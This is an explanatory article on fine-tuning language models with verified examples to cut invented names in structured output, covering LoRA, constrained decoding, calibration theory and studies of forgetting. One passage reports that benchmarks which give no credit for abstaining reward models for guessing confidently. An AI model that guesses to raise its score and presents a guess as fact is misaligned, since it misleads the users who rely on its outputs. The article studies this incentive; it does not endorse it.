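# Fine-tuning on verified examples to reduce hallucination in structured output, and where the gains fail

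## Structured output, hallucination and verified training pairs

Structured output is text that a program has to read, such as an SQL database query, a JSON file (a plain-text format of named fields and values), a function call, or a diagnosis code from a fixed list. Large language models write this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A typical error is to produce a name that looks right but doesn't exist. A common remedy is to train the model further on examples whose outputs have passed some check. This often helps considerably on inputs that resemble the examples. It helps on other inputs only in some cases, and in some cases a well-written prompt would have helped as much.

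Take the request "email me the weather forecast every day". Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2026), in *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production*, use almost the same request to illustrate the workflow language of a Microsoft automation product. Their printed example leaves the email call empty. With a subject and a body filled in, and the variable names shortened, the workflow looks like this:

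```
start    = Recurrence(frequency: "Day", interval: 1)
forecast = msnweather.TodaysForecast(location: "Seattle", units: "Imperial")
flowpush.SendEmailNotification(subject: "Today's weather", body: forecast)
```

The workflow starts once a day, fetches the forecast and mails it. One oddity is worth noticing now: the request never mentioned Seattle.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose a model omits the closing bracket on the second line. The code no longer parses, meaning the program reading it cannot work out its structure, and the user gets nothing.

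Suppose instead that the model writes `msnweather.DailyForecast`. The grammar is fine and the name is plausible, perhaps more plausible than the real one, since the user asked for something daily. But Microsoft's *MSN Weather* reference page lists only three actions, for current weather, today's forecast and tomorrow's forecast, so `DailyForecast` is an invented name. A parameter called `city` would also be invented, since the real one is `Location`.

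Now suppose the model calls the action for current weather. The output parses and every name in it is real, but the email that arrives each morning gives the current temperature and no forecast. This is valid but wrong output, which a parser or name list can't detect.

Definitions of "hallucination" vary. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the literature on generated code, applies the word to syntactic, runtime and functional errors, and to poor quality such as security holes. This makes it nearly a synonym for "bug". A narrower definition is more useful for structured output, where a hallucination is text that names something that does not exist or that the input does not support. Under this definition, a missing bracket is just a syntax error, but `DailyForecast` is a hallucination, and so is Seattle if neither the user nor the surrounding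 system supplied it. Output that runs without errors can therefore still contain hallucinations. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from data extraction in which a model returns valid JSON but fills an occupation field with "American country music artist", when the source text supports only "country music artist".

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A pretrained language model has learned to continue text by training on a very large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller set of inputs paired with desired outputs. For each pair, it adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the desired output more probable given the input. The loss, which measures prediction error, is normally computed only on the output tokens (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025), so the model is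 trained to write the workflow but not the request.

The same procedure made today's chat models usable. Early pretrained models only continued text, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how training on large collections of instructions and responses taught them to answer. An "unmodified" model in a comparison has therefore usually been fine-tuned by its developer for general use, but not trained further for the task being tested.

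Changing every weight of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices beside it, B and A, whose product they add on:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is very small. In GPT-3, a 2020 model, a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A together hold 98,304 when r = 4. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. With this method, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so one company can keep separate adapters for many customers.

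Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that, in tests on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the thin matrices could hold. LoRA also did worse when applied only to the model's attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done. The tests compared loss and did not directly count invented names, but they give little reason to blame LoRA itself when a model trained on a few thousand pairs fails.

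With or without LoRA, training shifts probabilities. It can make `DailyForecast` very unlikely. It cannot rule it out.

### What makes a pair "verified"

A verified pair is an input together with an output that has passed a stated check. Stating the check matters because checks differ widely in what they accept.

| Check, from weakest to strongest | Catches, in the weather workflow | Lets through |
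|---|---|---|
| It parses | a missing bracket | `DailyForecast` |
| Its names exist | `DailyForecast`; a parameter called `city` | a call that gives no location |
| It runs | the missing location | current weather sent in place of the forecast |
| It returns the right result | current weather sent in place of the forecast | code that is right only on the cases tested |
| A person has read it | a city that nobody asked for | whatever the reader overlooks |

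Parsing, name lookup and execution check only the output, so a valid workflow paired with the wrong request passes all three, and training on that pair teaches the model the wrong connection. This is a practical risk because developers often start with the output and write the request afterwards. Nair and colleagues sampled around 46,000 existing workflows and had GPT-4 write a request for each, with experts proofreading a sample. The workflows came from production use, so their names were probably sound, but whether each request fits its workflow depends on GPT-4 and the experts' spot checks. A model can easily omit a specific city when it summarises code in one sentence, which may be how a request that names no city ends up paired with a workflow for Seattle.

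Checking a result is only as reliable as the tests used. HumanEval, for years a standard set of programming problems, had too few tests per problem and some incorrect reference solutions, according to Lee and colleagues. A later extension, EvalPlus, raised the average to about 764 tests per problem. Human reviewers can miss errors too. Singh and colleagues had people and then a language model review their benchmark answers, but about 3% of randomly sampled text records still contained errors.

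The order in the table is therefore rough. Of the checks listed, only a careful human reader is likely to question Seattle, but a reader is also far more likely than a compiler to miss a misspelt parameter. The most trustworthy pairs have passed several checks, though people rarely review every pair in a large training set.

### Steering a model without training it

The simplest alternative to fine-tuning is an instruction such as "answer in JSON" or "use only the functions listed below". A schema makes the instruction precise by describing which fields or functions exist and how they fit together. A few fixed examples in the prompt show the model the pattern to follow.

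In *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations*, Yun, Uyehara and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families an overhead image of a cowpea plot and asked for a JSON file from which a simulator could rebuild it. They added a schema, examples and hints to the prompt one at a time. With instructions alone, the smallest Gemma model left out 1.13% of the required keys; once the prompt contained a schema, no model left out any. But without hints, every model's average error in counting plants was larger than the error from always answering with the median count, and adding examples sometimes increased it further. The error fell below one only when the prompt stated the number of plants.

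Retrieval automates that last step. A search runs on each request and places the closest matches in the prompt, either worked examples or function definitions. *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation* (Bassamzadeh and Methani, 2024) used both for the same family of Microsoft workflows. An example shows how calls fit together, and a definition gives a function's exact name and parameters, even if no example uses it. The main advantage over training is that a new function becomes available as soon as its definition enters the index. However, the search can miss the right function, and the model can fail to use what the search found.

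Constrained decoding does offer a limited guarantee. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm. At each step, the model scores every possible next token. A separate program checks the text so far against a grammar or list and marks the tokens that could still lead to permitted output. All other tokens are given zero probability before the next one is chosen. After `msnweather.`, only tokens that begin a real action remain, so the model cannot output `DailyForecast`. No amount of training can make that error impossible.

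Two things limit this, and the first is the software. Geng and colleagues ran six constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 real schemas and found that the best supported twice as many as the worst. On a set of large schemas from GitHub, the best open-source system produced compliant output for 41%, while OpenAI's system accepted only 9% but complied with every schema it accepted. Some systems were too strict and blocked legitimate output, while others let invalid output through. XGrammar did so in 38 of the 45 feature categories of an official test suite, compared with one for Guidance. These figures date from January 2025.

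The other limit would remain even in perfect software, because a constraint can encode only what its author knew before the request arrived. The action for current weather has to be on the permitted list, so the decoder allows it whatever the request. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) shows this limit in five small models on 14 hand-made tasks. Constraints brought all five to 100% schema validity, from as low as 78.6%. One task called for a web search followed by an email. The smallest model made the search call but never the email call, with or without constraints, because the schema required at least one call and the search satisfied it. With constraints, another model made both calls and earned full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Fourteen tasks are enough to show how such failures happen but too few to estimate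 how common they are.

Constraining a model's output format can also distort the content. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that is about to write "89,000" but writes "890000" because the decoder blocks the comma. In their own tests on three reasoning tasks, constraints raised accuracy slightly, by up to about four points, but they cite earlier work that found losses.

These methods can be combined. Nair and colleagues gave retrieved examples to a fine-tuned model, and a constraint can be applied to any model whose token scores are accessible.

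### Five ways an input can be unseen

Papers on fine-tuning commonly report results on "unseen" or "held-out" inputs, and the words cover very different degrees of novelty. There is no standard division. Five cases are worth keeping apart, here for a model trained on workflows like the one above:

1. New wording. "Drop me a line each morning with the outlook" calls for a workflow the model has met, described in other words.
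2. New combinations of known parts. The training pairs include weather forecasts and calendar entries, never together, and the user wants a calendar entry whenever rain is likely.
3. New names supplied in the prompt. The weather service has added a pollen forecast, and the prompt contains its definition.
4. New names not supplied. The user wants the pollen forecast and nothing in the prompt mentions one.
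5. New rules. The parts are familiar but the language now demands something different of them, say that every schedule must declare a time zone before anything else.

A random split of a dataset tests little beyond new wording and some new combinations. When an input requires a new function name that isn't supplied, no method can answer correctly except by luck, so the model should ask for clarification or say that the function is unavailable. Retrieval helps by supplying the name and a description of what the function does. An up-to-date list of names in a constrained decoder helps only partly, because it lets the model output the new name without telling it what the function does.

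Inputs can also change while names and rules stay the same, as happens with new wording. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned their largest Gemma model on simulated images and compared it with the original on 15 measures. The fine-tuned model did better on 12 measures when tested on further simulated images, but on only one when tested on photographs of real plots. Testing only on simulated images would therefore have made the fine-tuning look successful.

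### Why one score is not enough

Parse rate, invented-name rate and task accuracy measure different things, and one can improve while another gets worse. Nair and colleagues tested their general workflow model on twelve requests involving one customer's product before adding any pairs for that product to the training data. All twelve outputs parsed, but their average similarity to the correct workflows was only 0.06 out of 1.

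Models can also rank differently on validity and accuracy. In Singh and colleagues' April 2026 comparison of 21 models, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of schema-valid JSON, at 99.3%, and got 79.8% of individual values exactly right. GLM-4.7 produced valid JSON less often, 96.5% of the time, but got slightly more values right and more whole records perfect (50.8% against 46.9%). Exact matching gives no credit for "United States" where the answer is "American", so the gap between validity and accuracy overstates the real errors, but this strictness doesn't explain why the rankings differ.

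Bassamzadeh and Methani count invented function names only among workflows that parsed, so their rate can fall without any more workflows becoming usable. If 900 of 1,000 outputs parse and 90 of those contain an invented name, the rate is 10%. If a prompt change then makes 50 of those 90 fail to parse, the rate falls to 40 in 850, or 4.7%, but the number of usable workflows is still 810. A similar effect may have contributed to their results, where adding function definitions to a prompt with five examples cut the rate of invented function names by 4.3 percentage points and raised parse failures by 2.75. Nair and colleagues, working on the same product, count a workflow with an invented action as non-parsed because it fails to compile. The "non-parsed rates" in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

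The accuracy figure measures whether a workflow calls the right functions in the right order, but not whether the details passed to them are correct. Both Microsoft papers find the longest sequence of calls that a workflow shares, in order, with the correct workflow, allowing gaps, and divide its length by that of the longer workflow. The weather workflow scores two thirds if it gets the current weather instead of the forecast, but it scores 1 if it calls the right functions with the wrong city and schedule, such as Miami once a year.

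## How training on correct pairs lowers errors, and how it can cause new ones

A short calculation shows that training on correct outputs makes invented names less likely, but also makes some real names less likely. Researchers disagree more about whether fine-tuning a model on answers it could not derive from its input or earlier training can teach it to make things up. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with short factual questions.

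### One training step

Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these logits, z, into probabilities, π, that add up to one:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model has just written `msnweather.` and, for simplicity, has only three candidates for what comes next, the real name `TodaysForecast` and two invented ones, `DailyForecast` and `WeatherForecast`. If their logits are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5 respectively, their rounded probabilities are 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19. The model will write an invented name about 69% of the time.

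A verified pair supplies a target, p, which is 1 for the token in the correct output and 0 for every other token. The cross-entropy loss measures how far the probabilities are from the target:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log πᵢ

Since only `TodaysForecast` has a target above zero, the loss is minus the logarithm of its probability, here about 1.18. Training then needs the gradient, which tells it how the loss responds to a small change in each logit. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the standard result:

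∂L/∂zᵢ = πᵢ − pᵢ

This is the predicted probability minus the target. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, far larger than a real one, a single step has this effect:

| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Target | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `TodaysForecast` (real) | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1 | −0.69 | 1.69 | 0.57 |
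| `DailyForecast` (invented) | 1.50 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| `WeatherForecast` (invented) | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

Training on correct pairs makes the nonexistent `DailyForecast` less likely without any example that marks it as wrong. The downward push on each wrong candidate equals its current probability, so training acts most strongly on the mistakes the model is most likely to make. The push weakens as a mistake becomes rarer, which is one reason training never brings its probability to zero.

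Correct pairs teach a model which names to use in situations like those in the pairs, and only indirectly which names exist. Every number in the table would stay the same if the invented name `WeatherForecast` were replaced with the real action for tomorrow's forecast. Making that action less likely is right for this request, because the user wants today's forecast. Other pairs, in which users ask about tomorrow, will make it more likely again. But if no training pair uses the action, training makes it less likely just as it does an invented name. This could easily happen with the kind of data that Nair and colleagues used, since a sample of existing workflows will contain few examples of any function that customers rarely call. The fine-tuned model may then fail to call the function even when a user asks for exactly what it does.

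Real names usually take several tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the same pull, from the model's prediction towards the target, acts at every position of a longer output. At each position, the model sees the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have written different ones. If `TodaysForecast` consists of the tokens `Todays` and `Forecast`, training raises the probability of `Todays` after `msnweather.`, which also makes an invented `TodaysWeather` more likely. Training at the next position counteracts this by raising the probability of `Forecast` after `Todays`.

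The table also simplifies training by changing the logits directly. Real training changes the weights, which all requests share, so a step that raises the logit for `TodaysForecast` on "email me the weather forecast every day" will also raise it somewhat on "drop me a line each morning with the outlook". Without this spillover, fine-tuning would help only on requests the model had already seen, but it can also make previously correct answers wrong.

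### Small error rates add up

A structured output usually contains several names, and one wrong name can stop all of it from working. The weather workflow has three function names and six parameter names. If a model gets each name wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, an output with n names contains at least one wrong name with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If an output contains six names and each has a 3% chance of being wrong, about 17% of outputs will contain at least one wrong name. Cutting the error rate per name to 0.5% lowers that share to 3%.

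Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that doesn't know a service will probably get both its function name and its parameters wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer outputs. In the extreme case where the six names are either all right or all wrong, fine-tuning cuts faulty outputs from 3% to 0.5%. The ratio is about the same as with independent errors, but users would notice the improvement much less.

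The formula also applies when training increases errors. If the error rate per name rises from 0.5% to 1%, the share of faulty outputs nearly doubles, from 3.0% to 5.9%.

### Why models get rare names wrong

Pretraining uses the same loss, cross-entropy, on far more text. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If three quarters of the passages about a task use one function and a quarter use another, the best prediction gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies is well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a calibrated model will make errors on some kinds of fact even if its training text contains none.

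Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging whether statements are valid, on a test where half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. Spelling mistakes are easy to recognise because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that has never come across someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If it gives a date, it will almost always be wrong. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

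To estimate how common such errors should be, they use an idea of Alan Turing's. In a sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. Facts that appear once in the training text therefore indicate how many facts are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model, meaning one that has only been through pretraining, should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections:

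error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this bound, s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays, with s at 20%, a perfectly calibrated model and 100 million examples, the bound is 18%.

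*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) confirmed the pattern in simulations, where the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the data, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of pairs may have a similar effect, because it makes the model more confident in the names it has seen than their frequency in ordinary text justifies.

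Function names are partly predictable from rules and partly arbitrary. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where the bound originated, separates facts that rules can settle from arbitrary ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the later work, draws the same contrast between recurring regularities such as grammar and one-off details. In code, the closing bracket after a list of parameters is a regularity, while the choice of `TodaysForecast` over `DailyForecast` is arbitrary and can't be inferred from general programming knowledge. We would therefore expect a pretrained model to get syntax right nearly always, the names in popular libraries right usually, and the names in a company's private software wrong often.

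Verified pairs help because they repeat function names, so a function that occurs in 200 training workflows is no longer a rare fact. But pairs sampled from real use will include some functions only once and others never, and a large catalogue may have many of both. The theorem doesn't give an error rate for this situation. It applies to calibrated models, and fine-tuned models may not be calibrated. With 5,000 examples, the third term alone is greater than 1, so the bound is negative and doesn't rule out any error rate. The bound is also negative when a list is very short, because 2/E is then large.

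Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. A workflow generator could likewise decline a request when it finds no suitable function. They think benchmarks discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which grades code changes by running tests. When a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. For example, if a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, a wrong answer should lose nine points and a right one should earn one. A team that chooses between fine-tuned models by counting correct workflows creates the same incentive to guess,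 unless it also penalizes incorrect ones.

### Does fine-tuning teach guessing?

Training pairs might encourage a model to guess even if every answer in them is correct. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk, which the technology site The Decoder summarised. He described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning to turn that graph into answers. If a training pair asks for the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains it, the model learns to answer from the graph. If the next pair asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph doesn't contain it, the correct answer "Solo" trains the model to give a title without having that fact. The people who write the training answers can't see the graph, so they can't avoid such pairs. Schulman expected the problem to be just as bad when a small model trains on the answers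 of a larger one whose graph contains more facts.

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) explains how training on correct pairs can cause new errors. If a model doesn't know the answer in a pair, it may just memorise that pair, which does little harm or good. But training is meant to make the model generalise, and if it generalises from such pairs, it learns to make things up. Goldberg concluded that models need reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores answers the model produces itself, and made-up answers tend to score badly.

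Leo Gao described the underlying problem in a 2021 post titled *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations. When a demonstrator acts on knowledge the model lacks, the model can only guess that knowledge and act as confidently as if the guess were a fact. For instance, the builder of the Seattle workflow knew the city, but the request doesn't name it. A model trained on enough such pairs will learn to fill in a city without indicating that it guessed. Gao's remedy would be to put the missing information into the prompt, though he thought this impractical in general because people leave so much unsaid.

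Supervised training may be more practical for structured output. Goldberg limited his argument to questions that a model has to answer from memory, and considered supervised training very effective when the supplied text contains the answer, as in summarising a document. Choosing a function name is mostly a matter of reading if the prompt defines the available functions. Otherwise, the model has to rely on memory, and Schulman's argument applies.

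Commenters on Goldberg's piece raised objections. One pointed out that fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, so it can add a missing fact to the graph as well as train the model to state it. After enough training on the pair about Han Solo, the model may know the title. Another cited results for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, in which supervised fine-tuning led to fewer hallucinations than either no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. A third replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. Supervised fine-tuning still led to fewer hallucinations than no fine-tuning, which is evidence against any claim that fine-tuning generally makes hallucination worse.

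Later work gave the argument some support. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's wrong answers to questions beyond its knowledge tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. Changing those answers, for instance to "I don't know", changed how the model answered unfamiliar questions.

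### Training on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect in a controlled experiment by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023, on questions such as "Where is Paris located?" This experiment and the ones below used factual questions and didn't count invented function or column names, so applying their results to structured output is an inference.

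The researchers first tested what the model already knew. They asked it each question in ten prompts, each with a different random set of four worked examples, and collected the most likely answer and 16 random samples from each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each resulting model on questions outside its training set.

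The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after five to ten epochs, or passes through the training data. By then the model had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the training set made almost no difference at that point. But after 50 epochs the model had learned everything in the training set and did worse on the test questions, especially if many of the training facts had been unknown. When all of them were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% at its peak to 25.8%. On facts that the original model had always got right, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

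A linear formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / size of training set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / size of training set)

Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the training set lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, while learning the same number of known facts raised it by about 0.7. The same effects appeared, at less than half the size, on seven kinds of question that weren't in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded something. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without relying on its existing knowledge, as Schulman had predicted.

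Stopping training at the best point and leaving out the unknown facts each avoided most of the damage. However, training only on facts that the model always got right gave lower accuracy (40.5%) than training on facts that it got right some of the time (43.6%).

The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts in the training data with "I don't know". When half of the training facts were unknown, the ordinary model at its best got 43% of the test questions right and 57% wrong. The relabelled version answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right, which works out to 36% of all questions right, 22% wrong and 41% unanswered. Relabelling lost some correct answers but prevented many more wrong ones, which may be a good trade for a tool that sends emails or changes records.

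In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried filtering with longer, more realistic answers. Their training set contained 3,468 responses from a public collection of conversations. A helper model, gpt-5-mini, split each response into separate claims and wrote five questions about every claim that required knowledge. If the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, couldn't recall a claim consistently, the helper removed that claim and rewrote the response. About a fifth of the claims that required knowledge failed the test.

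Becker and colleagues then asked for biographies of 500 people. Going by their published percentages, the model trained on the original responses made about 5,100 claims that Wikipedia supported and 9,000 that it didn't. The model trained on the rewritten responses made about 2,600 supported claims and 2,000 unsupported ones, and it declined to answer for 252 people. The first model had made false claims about nearly all of those people. A milder filter from earlier work, based on the probability the model assigned to each claim, kept about 5,000 supported claims but left 6,100 unsupported ones. The researchers describe their result as a more cautious policy for answering, since the model also made fewer true statements.

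### Similar names interfere with each other

A later study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), instead explains the damage as forgetting. It counts a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

Their main experiments used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model. The researchers trained it on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts it had reliably known before training. Within one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. As the model then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%, and levelled off once it had learned them. When they left the unknown facts out of the training set, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed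 stable and finished at 96%.

Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, behaved the same way. Their accuracy on held-out facts ended at 85–86%, compared with 95–97% when training included only known facts. Accuracy fell further on facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had got right only some of the time, from 64% to 43%. Leaving out the unknown facts also did harm. Training on only well-known facts cut accuracy on facts that the model could barely recall from 15–17% to 4–5%, while ordinary training left it at about 14%.

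If the same two stages occur in structured output, a model should learn the layout of a workflow language early and the unfamiliar names later. Stopping training early would then limit forgetting, but the model might not yet have learned the names it needs.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model might have learned to guess. It might have run out of capacity, so that new facts displaced old ones. Or the new facts might have interfered with old ones that the model represents similarly. To distinguish between these explanations, they made up places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as `Loc_fcfb46ee`. Both sets of facts were equally new to the model, and it learned all of them.

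The effects on real places were very different. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out facts dropped by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers the drop stayed between 0 and 4 points, whether there were a thousand new facts or a million. The researchers also made intermediate versions by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like key with random ones. Before any training, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of key was to its representations of real cities. After training on 10,000 facts of each kind, forgetting followed the same order:

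| Key | Similarity to real cities before training (cosine) | Drop in accuracy on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Limited capacity can't easily explain this, since a million random identifiers should fill a model at least as fast as ten thousand names. The result is also evidence against the explanation that the model learned a general habit of guessing. Each set trained the model equally often to give answers it hadn't known, so such a habit should have caused similar damage with each set.

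The data could still fit a more selective habit, in which the model learns to guess only on questions about keys like `Loc_fcfb46ee`, which look nothing like ordinary questions. Measurements inside the model make this less likely as the full explanation. The representations of held-out places shifted by about 5% while the model learned the format. The shift then grew to about 11% when the new places had name-like keys, but stayed near 5% when the keys were random. We would expect this pattern if the new facts were directly disturbing the old ones.

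The experiment measured only facts that the model had learned before fine-tuning, so it didn't test the part of Schulman's argument about how a model responds when it hasn't learned the answer. Kang and colleagues studied that case, and their findings fit the guessing account. Both mechanisms may be real, with interference damaging facts a model has learned and imitation shaping its answers about facts it hasn't.

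Some evidence also supports a third mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the key entity in a question, such as a person or place. The risk was greatest when a whole type of knowledge was new to the model, and even a small amount of such data could then noticeably increase hallucination. For structured output, the closest parallel is a private workflow language in which every function is new to the model.

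Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simple model of memory, which extends the calculation with the three weather functions. Suppose the model trains on a new subject j with the answer a. The logit of any answer y for an older subject h then changes by

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, each k is the model's internal vector for a subject, each u is a vector for an answer, and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. The term u_a − ū is again target minus prediction. The last factor determines how much the update also affects the older subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan, because the two subjects have similar vectors. If this happens often enough, "Greece" scores higher than "Italy".

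The formula predicts which kind of key will do more damage, but not how much. In the table's raw figures, even random identifiers have a fair amount in common with real cities, yet they caused little forgetting. The researchers call the account qualitative.

Different services often give similar names to similar functions, such as sending an email. If the account applies to function names, teaching a model one product's names could make it worse at recalling those of a similar product. Learning arbitrary codes would do less damage to existing knowledge, even if they are hard to memorise. Developers couldn't simply remove the overlap, because the similarity between "email me the weather forecast" and "drop me a line with the outlook" is what allows training on one to help with the other.

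### Two ways to limit forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts but penalises changes in its other predictions. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy. Training then continued on known and unknown facts together, with an extra term in the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (divergence from the saved copy's predictions)

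The divergence compares the two models' whole probability distributions at each token of the training examples. In the worked example, cross-entropy alone treats every name other than `TodaysForecast` as equally wrong. The extra term also depends on how the saved copy divided probability among the other names, so it partly protects a real alternative that had a high probability in the copy. It gives the same protection to an invented name that had a high probability, which could be a drawback for a model that often invented names before fine-tuning.

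Self-distillation worked well on factual questions. Accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points in ordinary training, and the model still learned 93% of the unknown facts, compared with 95%. Methods that restrict changes to the weights helped much less. LoRA, for instance, ended at 81% or 83% on held-out facts, depending on the size of its matrices, while ordinary training ended at 78% and self-distillation at 91%.

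The other remedy was to train only the attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers froze the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and store many of the model's facts. Accuracy on held-out facts stayed at 93%, and the model still learned the format, but it learned only 1% of the unknown facts. The method prevents forgetting by keeping the model from learning new facts that could interfere. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights no longer prevented forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one matrix in each attention layer.

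Both remedies also worked on more typical training data. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, without sorting them into known and unknown. Accuracy on held-out facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. A judge model preferred the model's responses to reference answers 38.8% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 50.5% after ordinary training, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training. The judge compared responses to only 200 test instructions, so the differences in preference between the three methods could easily be due to chance.

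For structured output, the choice between attention-only training and self-distillation would depend on where the names come from. A model that has to remember a product's function names needs to learn new facts. Attention-only training would probably prevent this, so self-distillation is more promising. If the prompt already supplies the names, the model mainly has to learn how to select and combine them, and a method that keeps it from memorising new facts might do little harm.

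## Package names in generated code

Unlike the experiments on forgetting, which used factual questions, a study of software packages counted invented names directly. Fine-tuning brought a large gain but also a large loss. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that a program can install from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model names a package that isn't in the registry, the installation fails. Invented names are also a security risk, because a developer who trusts one could install malicious software.

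### How often models invented packages

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Three models were commercial (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), and the other 13 had public weights, including several sizes of CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. About half of the programming tasks were popular Stack Overflow questions, and another language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The team presented the experiment at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

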